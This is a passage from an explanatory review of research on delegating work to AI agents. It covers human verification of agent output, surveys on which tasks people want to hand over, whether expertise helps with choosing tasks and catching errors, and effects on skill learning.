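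A programmer who looks only at her own output may therefore overestimate the time saved by delegating to an agent, because a colleague spends part of that time checking the agent's work. Few insurance analysts have a reviewer for every letter, so most must either check the letters themselves or leave them unchecked. One experienced participant in the think-aloud study, who handed the entire task to several agents, told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

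### What people say they want to delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from finding recipes to suggesting diagnoses. Respondents were most willing to delegate communication and travel tasks, and less willing to delegate tasks involving their health or professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these other factors.

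Many respondents were happy for an agent to do most of a task if they could oversee it or make the final decision. The paper also describes an earlier survey by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 work tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in that survey most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and on almost half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

These answers don't reliably predict what people will do. In the think-aloud study, participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Final approval is also a weak safeguard if the person giving it can't see what is wrong, as with the 11 flawed models.

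### Whether expertise helps

Knowing a field could help someone decide what to delegate to AI or find the mistakes afterwards. The evidence that it helps with deciding isn't encouraging. The developers in the 2025 trial knew their projects extremely well but still used AI in ways that slowed them down. Their knowledge let them judge the code, but to decide whether to delegate, they also needed to know how much explaining and correcting the AI would require.

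Experts have more to lose than beginners when they delegate to AI, so benefiting less from it doesn't mean they are worse at delegating. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which AI-drafted text lowered the quality of experts' advertisements, while AI feedback on people's own drafts improved those of non-experts. Hou and colleagues (2025) found that having AI execute design work helped only novices, and slowed experts down without making their work more creative. A beginner can gain by handing over everything, without judging what to delegate, but an expert is better than the AI at more of the tasks and has to choose more carefully to gain anything.

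Expertise seems to help more with catching errors, though not reliably. In the think-aloud study, the only two people who recognised the flaw in the prediction models or deliberately avoided it were experienced data scientists. But four of the six experts who produced a model missed the flaw in their own. Three of the eight experts couldn't answer any of the questions about their own work, because they had left nearly everything to the agent.

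The two who recognised the flaw had broken the problem into steps and questioned the agent's choices along the way, rather than handing over the whole task and checking the result at the end. For open-ended work, choosing what to hand over and catching errors may depend on each other. An expert who keeps the decisions about method is better placed to see when the agent gets one wrong, but a beginner who does the same may gain little because she doesn't know which decisions matter. One designer asked the agent good questions for the whole session and had built almost nothing by the end.

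Delegation may also affect whether people acquire or keep the expertise they need to judge the work. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which practising patent lawyers drafted better documents with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than a control group, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. The juniors' results were more often either poor or good, which Autor and colleagues interpret as AI helping some of them learn and replacing learning for others.

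In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop.

Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly. A typical difference between users in these signs was associated with about 6% less improvement in ratings. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. Yao suggests that the contests select people who use AI to help them practise rather than as a substitute for practice. But the signs of AI use are indirect, and a programmer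 already near her limit might also solve problems quickly and improve slowly without using AI.
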